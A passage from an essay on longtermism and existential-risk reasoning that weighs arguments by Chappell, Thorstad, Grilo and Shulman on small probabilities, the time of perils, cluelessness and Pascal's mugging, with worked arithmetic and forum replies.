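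Chappell suggested that A could put the risk in the 50th century at one in 1,000 and assume it halves each century after that. tobycrisford replied that the risk would then be about 10⁻¹⁸ by the 100th century, which seemed just as overconfident, but later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk doesn't need to fall nearly so fast.

Suppose that humanity has already survived M centuries and that the risk in century N, if we reach it, is c/N for some constant c. The chance of surviving through century N is:

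(1 − c/(M + 1)) × (1 − c/(M + 2)) × … × (1 − c/N) ≈ (M/N)ᶜ

This holds because the logarithm of 1 − c/k is close to −c/k when k is large, and the sum of 1/k from M + 1 to N is close to the logarithm of N/M. The expected number of further centuries is the sum of these chances over every N after M. That sum is roughly Mᶜ times the sum of 1/Nᶜ, which grows without limit if c is 1 or less and is finite if c is more than 1. If c = 2, for example, the expected number is M − 1, so a species that had lasted 3,000 centuries could expect about 3,000 more.

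This answers the charge of overconfidence. Under A with c = 1, the risk in the 50 millionth century is one in 50 million, which is not a rash estimate for a species that has already lasted that long. Relatedly, Tarsney points out that if the risk is constant but unknown, each century we survive is evidence that it is low, so our estimate should fall over time.

But the derivation doesn't show that the risk *will* fall like this. Even if it does, the expected future is infinite only because of ever smaller chances of ever longer survival. With c = 1, a species 3,000 centuries old has only an even chance of lasting another 3,000, and the universe may not last long enough for the longest survival times. If we stop counting when the last stars burn out, which Tarsney puts at about 10¹⁴ years from now, the expected future is about 59,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would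 then be worth about two centuries of human life. That is 20 times the Simple Model's figure, but it isn't astronomical unless later centuries are worth far more than ours. tobycrisford also still had reservations about letting small chances of high stakes drive our decisions.

### When the stakes cancel out

Chappell allows one exception to the principle. A small chance of an enormously good outcome doesn't make an act valuable if an equal chance of an equally bad outcome cancels it. Suppose surviving this century gives us a 1% chance of a future worth 1,000,000 and a 1% chance of a permanent tyranny worth −1,000,000. These cancel, so only the ordinary outcomes matter. But if the chance of tyranny is 0.5%, survival has an expected value of about 5,000.

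When the commenter TFD asked whether a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough, Chappell replied that it creates high stakes on its own, but that other possibilities might outweigh it. These don't have to be exact opposites of the good outcome, since many moderate harms could add up to the same amount. So one credible high-stakes model is a reason to look at the other extreme possibilities, but we can't know whether they outweigh it until we have. Chappell thinks the good possibilities are more credible than their opposites.

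People who believe in cluelessness deny that we can make such judgements about the distant future. The philosophers Amanda Askell and Sven Neth argue that the effects of our actions become harder and harder to predict, until we have no idea what they will be. Chappell replies that this is just one model, and that it gives us no reason for or against preventing a nuclear war. If we give it half our credence and give the other half to a model on which prevention is good in the long run, prevention is still the better choice overall. He compares the cluelessness model to nihilism, the view that nothing matters, which also gives us no reason to choose one act over another.

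Anthony DiGiovanni thought this might work if cluelessness means that the expected long-run effect is exactly zero. But on a stronger version of cluelessness, our evidence is too vague to support any exact figure. Someone might be able to say only that an act's expected long-run value is between −20,000 and 30,000. Suppose they give half their credence to this view and half to a model on which the act is worth 1,000. The range becomes −9,500 to 15,500, which still includes both positive and negative values, so they still can't say whether the act is worth doing. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, because a modest improvement doesn't settle the choice.

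Chappell responds, as in the essay on fallibilism, by denying that our evidence is so vague. In the example, a confident model worth more than 20,000 would also bring the whole range above zero. But the vague range is about the same distant future, so if that future could be much larger, the range probably gets wider too. Someone who thinks our evidence is that vague can accept all of Chappell's arithmetic and still not know what to do.

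## Must a small probability be supported by evidence before it counts?

Chappell's arithmetic shows that a 1% chance matters a great deal when the stakes are enormous, but it doesn't establish which claims about the future should be given a 1% probability. Thorstad made this point in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, an essay published on his blog, Reflective Altruism, on 26 December 2025.

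### The gambit

Thorstad thinks that the claims behind longtermism, including the time of perils hypothesis, are implausible to begin with and that nobody has given enough evidence for them. He calls one reply the nontrivial probability gambit. In this reply, the longtermist disputes neither point but still gives the claim a small but significant probability, and argues that the stakes are high enough for that probability to matter.

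He quotes Chappell's remark about 1% as an example. Another comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who supposes a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. The expected number of people is then 10⁴⁸, so cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives.

Thorstad objects that anyone can invent more claims like these. The best-known case is Pascal's Wager, which holds that we should believe in God because the reward would be infinite if God exists. Critics answer that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He argues that we should reject this scenario as implausible, and that it would be silly to invent a pleasant future to balance it. But then we must also ask whether the time of perils hypothesis is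 plausible.

In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, Chappell replied that the carols are nowhere near as credible as a time of perils. The commenter David T pointed out that Chappell gave neither a probability for the carols nor an argument that it was below 1%. On David T's reading, Thorstad meant that any one of countless imaginable futures has a trivial probability until someone gives a reason to single it out, not that bad futures cancel good ones.

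David Mathers offered some reasons to think safety is likelier than the carols. The carols are much more specific, just as predicting a crate-stacking robot on Mars nicknamed Carol is more specific than predicting cars on Mars. More importantly, people generally don't want humans to die and may keep working to prevent it for millions of years, whereas hardly anyone will ever want the carols. Wanting safety doesn't guarantee it, but it is some evidence that safety is the likelier of the two.

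Thorstad also argues that most strong claims about the far future *must* have very low probabilities, because rival claims can't all be true. If a million futures exclude one another, at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. But this argument depends on how finely we divide up the future. Any exact sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, yet the chance of getting more heads than tails is almost one half. The time of perils hypothesis covers a huge number of exact futures, so we can't work out its probability by counting its rivals.

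### Multiplying the claims

Thorstad's better point is that the largest estimates depend on a narrow version of the hypothesis. Existential risk must be very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century. It must then fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Longtermists often add that population and welfare will grow enormously and that bad outcomes are fairly unlikely. Thorstad doubts that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1%, and doesn't think even 10⁻¹⁵ is obviously low enough.

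Each use of the gambit therefore reduces the expected value by some orders of magnitude. Two independent claims with a 1% chance each have a joint probability of one in 10,000, and twelve have a joint probability of 10⁻²⁴. Multiplying by that probability would reduce the 10²⁸ lives in the example from Bentham's Bulldog to 10,000 expected lives. Bentham's Bulldog used the gambit again three days later to defend fanaticism, and Thorstad warned against using it so often.

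The multiplication is different if the claims depend on one another. The chance that A and B are both true is the chance of A times the chance of B *given* A. If A and B each have a 1% chance, but B would be 50% likely if A were true, the chance of both is 0.5%, fifty times as high as if they were independent. If the first of twelve claims has a 1% chance and each of the others is 80% likely given those before it, the chance that all twelve are true is 0.01 × 0.8¹¹, or about one in 1,200.

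The claims in a time of perils probably depend on one another. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, suggests that a single benign superintelligence might neutralise the other existential risks. That one event could make the risk fall quickly and far, and stay low. Similarly, if each of the next 10,000 centuries independently has a 99.9% chance of staying safe, the chance that they all do is only about one in 22,000. But if one lasting arrangement protects them all, that chance equals the chance of getting the arrangement.

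Dependence can also lower the joint probability. If the risk is high now because people handle new technology badly, that is a reason to doubt that it will soon become tiny.

### Who has to provide the evidence?

Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He said the 1% was illustrative, and that he wrote the post to make a point about how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the right probability is negligible.

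That is a fair account of the post's main purpose. But Chappell also wrote in it that the time of perils hypothesis *should* shape our judgements of expected value, which follows only if its probability is high enough. In a footnote, he calls such scenarios "vastly more substantively credible" than the promises of a con artist, but he gives little argument for this. So Chappell has shown that the stakes are high *if* the hypothesis has anything like a 1% chance, while Thorstad disputes that it does.

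Thorstad and Chappell disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks a strong claim without much evidence should get a trivial probability by default. Chappell replied that people differ over which claims are strong. Thorstad had called the idea that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive", while Chappell finds dismissing it much stranger. Chappell thinks a sceptic is "just stacking the deck" if they treat their own starting point as correct until others provide extensive argument.

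As evidence of what other philosophers find plausible, Thorstad wrote that almost all his academic readers are less confident than he is in the claims he criticises, and that journals mostly reject his critical papers because editors or referees think the targets too weak to deserve an answer. One editor described some of the arguments as "silly napkin-math". Mathers was sceptical, since leading journals often publish longtermist philosophy and had also published Thorstad's criticisms of it. Mathers guessed that most philosophers would call the time of perils hypothesis "definitely quite unlikely" and have no firmer view. Neither that view nor an editor's dismissal helps us choose between a probability of 1% and one of 10⁻¹⁵.

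Chappell is right that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer a reason. But longtermists are often trying to change minds. They ask donors to pass up fairly certain benefits to poor people for uncertain benefits to future people, so in practice much of the burden of offering reasons falls on them.

### Shulman's case for lasting safety

Chappell did point to an argument for the hypothesis, which Carl Shulman had made in a forum comment in September 2022. *Duration of the time of perils*, a reference entry on the same forum, also sets it out. Shulman thinks that a civilisation that survives the next few centuries will probably become very hard to destroy:

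- Wealth and technology would protect it from natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological threats.
- Advanced technology would allow neutral countries to live through a nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production would shorten supply chains, so industry could regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space would survive a disaster elsewhere.
- Aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, would block attacks by misaligned AI.
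- AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman put the chance of reaching such a state at more than 50%, and the risk once there at around one in a million per century. At that rate, humanity could expect to last about a million more centuries. Suppose we cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%, and survivors have an even chance of reaching safety immediately afterwards. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 centuries of human life. If the chance of reaching safety is only 1%, the gain is 200 centuries. At a chance of one in 200,000, the gain is a tenth of a century, the same as in Thorstad's simplest model.

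So a sceptic needs a probability far below 1%, though it needn't be anywhere near as low as 10⁻¹⁵. Shulman gives reasons for the hypothesis, so someone who relies on them isn't playing the gambit.

The reasons are brief, however, and several depend on AI being aligned. Another commenter thought attacks by misaligned AI might keep the risk at 1–5% per century, which would reduce humanity's expected future to 100 centuries at most. Shulman replied that a rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered by aligned ones and would find no spare resources to grow. That seems plausible if nearly all AI is aligned by then, but people worried about AI doubt that it will be. An AI police force that can enforce a treaty for billions of years could also enforce a tyranny for that long. Shulman also warned against saying that the future is 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present, partly because we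 might be living in a simulation that someone could shut down.

### Can we change the odds?

Even if a vast future is reasonably likely, we may not be able to make it more likely. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) argues that the only obvious effect of preventing extinction in the next few decades is to make the worst futures less likely. The probability taken from those futures may go to ones that are barely better, such as one in which the last human dies a year later. Grilo compares this to a pen that disappears from a desk. In ten minutes it could in theory have travelled 180 million kilometres at the speed of light, but it is much more likely to be somewhere in the house.

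In the thread about Thorstad's essay, Grilo told Chappell that delaying the extinction of ten billion people by one second would add only 317 years of human life in total. Chappell replied that it seems reasonably credible that we can secure a vast future if we avoid extinction this century, and that Grilo was relying on a single model of how the future will go. Grilo answered that a properly weighted set of models leads to the same conclusion. For an effort to have astronomical value, the future would have to be astronomically good with it and practically worthless without it, which Grilo found "super implausible".

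In a comment on Grilo's original post, finm imagined a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island whose only hope is a dangerous week on a raft. If they survive the week, they can expect to live for decades. Humanity might likewise have a long future if it survives the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose an effort raises humanity's chance of survival by one in 1,000, and 1% of the worlds it saves go on to have a vast future. The effort then raises the chance of a vast future by one in 100,000. Grilo could answer that a world that needed rescuing is probably fragile and will soon need rescuing again. But even if that makes a vast future ten times less likely for such a world, the effort still raises the chance of one by one in a million.

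Grilo gets a result of practically zero by assuming that the effect of an effort fades exponentially, in proportion to e⁻ᵛ for a future containing v lives. On this scale, the effect fades within a few lives. If we measure v in units of 10⁵² lives instead, Grilo's expected future of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives gives e^(−1.4), or about 0.25. The result depends on the scale, which nobody has measured. Chappell didn't estimate how much any effort improves the odds of a vast future, and Grilo knew of no such estimate based on evidence.

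Grilo also distrusts weights that people guess without thinking about the stakes. A weight that seems modest can still ruin the result if the answer attached to it is extreme enough. One example is asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance, where the correct answer is the 2nd. If 60% choose 2 and the rest split evenly between 20 and 200, the average is 45.2. Even if each wrong answer gets a weight of only 3.33%, the average is 9.19.

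The example works because physicists know how gravity behaves. Nobody can check weights on the far future in the same way, so Grilo's warning is serious, but it doesn't establish how small those weights should be. Chappell had no further argument for people who don't find astronomical stakes credible.

### Pascal's mugger

Chappell did say that Grilo's approach sounded like their own way of dealing with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. You doubt it, but the stranger can keep raising the promise until the expected value of paying seems to exceed the cost. Chappell's answer is to lower your credence in proportion to the size of the promise. If your credence in a promise to save X lives is never above 0.001/X, the expected benefit never exceeds a thousandth of a life, however large X gets.

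There is a principled reason to treat AI risk differently from the mugger's promise. The mugger can add zeros at will without making the promise any more believable, whereas the evidence for AI risk, such as rapid progress and worried experts, doesn't depend on how many people might live later. The probabilities also tend to be much higher. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, and that most people who work on AI safety don't think the risk is that small.

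The distinction is much less clear for the value of the far future, because anyone can add zeros to a future population too. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger who exploits Pascal's descendant using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. If we reduced our credence in proportion to the size of the future, its astronomical value would disappear, just as the value of the mugger's promise does. Chappell finds a vast future more credible than the mugger's promise, and so doesn't reduce their credence in this way. That may be a good judgement, but it doesn't give anyone else a rule to apply.

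Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a certain limit. Thorstad notes that the Marquis de Condorcet set the limit at around one in 100,000, Borel at one in a million, and Bradley Monton at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. A $100 donation's proportional share of that chance is 10⁻¹², well above Monton's limit. But if the benefit also depends on two independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, the probability falls to 10⁻¹⁶, and Monton would ignore it. The donor might reply that we should judge everyone's donations together, and Thorstad accepts that this would make the probability much higher.

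### Refusing to give a number

Some people would rather not estimate such things at all. Chappell argues against them in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think*, which he wrote after giving $1,000 to the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that tries to reduce the suffering of shrimp. Donors have to divide their money somehow. If they won't compare shrimp with people because nobody can do so precisely, they will follow their feelings, and the shrimp will effectively count for nothing. Chappell thinks even a rough estimate would probably be closer to the truth than zero.

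The commenter titotal worried that such estimates are often gut feelings with a number attached. Chappell agreed that we shouldn't trust numbers blindly and that it's reasonable to discount those with weak support. Another commenter made a better objection, saying that Chappell had overlooked the option of suspending judgement about how our actions affect total welfare across the universe and deciding on other grounds, such as moral views that don't depend on that total.

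Suspending judgement differs from estimating zero, because zero is a definite estimate. Someone who suspends judgement about the far future and gives to a clinic hasn't implicitly estimated what future people are worth. Chappell is still right that future people get nothing from this donor, just as they would get nothing from one who estimated zero. But that doesn't show that the donor has reasoned badly. Chappell would need to show that some estimate is better supported than having none.

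### If only people now alive count

Chappell's basic argument doesn't require a vast future. If we count only people now alive, it doesn't matter whether safety will last for a billion years or how many people could live in space. The doubts about Shulman's case, about future populations and about welfare across the universe therefore affect only the longtermist argument.

Thorstad's demand for evidence affects both cases, because he also thinks the claim that AI poses a significant near-term risk is implausible and poorly supported. Grilo's warning about guessed weights affects both too, since Chappell's percentages are guesses. The case for people now alive also starts with a smaller expected loss, so extra uncertain claims could make it negligible sooner. If it depended on two more independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, an expected loss of four million lives would fall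 to 400, and with four more it would fall to less than one. But this case needs fewer claims, and Chappell gives some evidence for the chance that superintelligence arrives soon. Pascal's mugger is also less of a threat to it, because nobody can promise to save more than eight billion people who are already alive. Someone who gives the promise less than a one in eight billion chance expects it to save less than one life.

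Both arguments need precautions that work, but the longtermist argument needs their effect to last much longer. Delaying extinction by fifty years would let most of today's adults live out their lives, but it would achieve little of what longtermists want.
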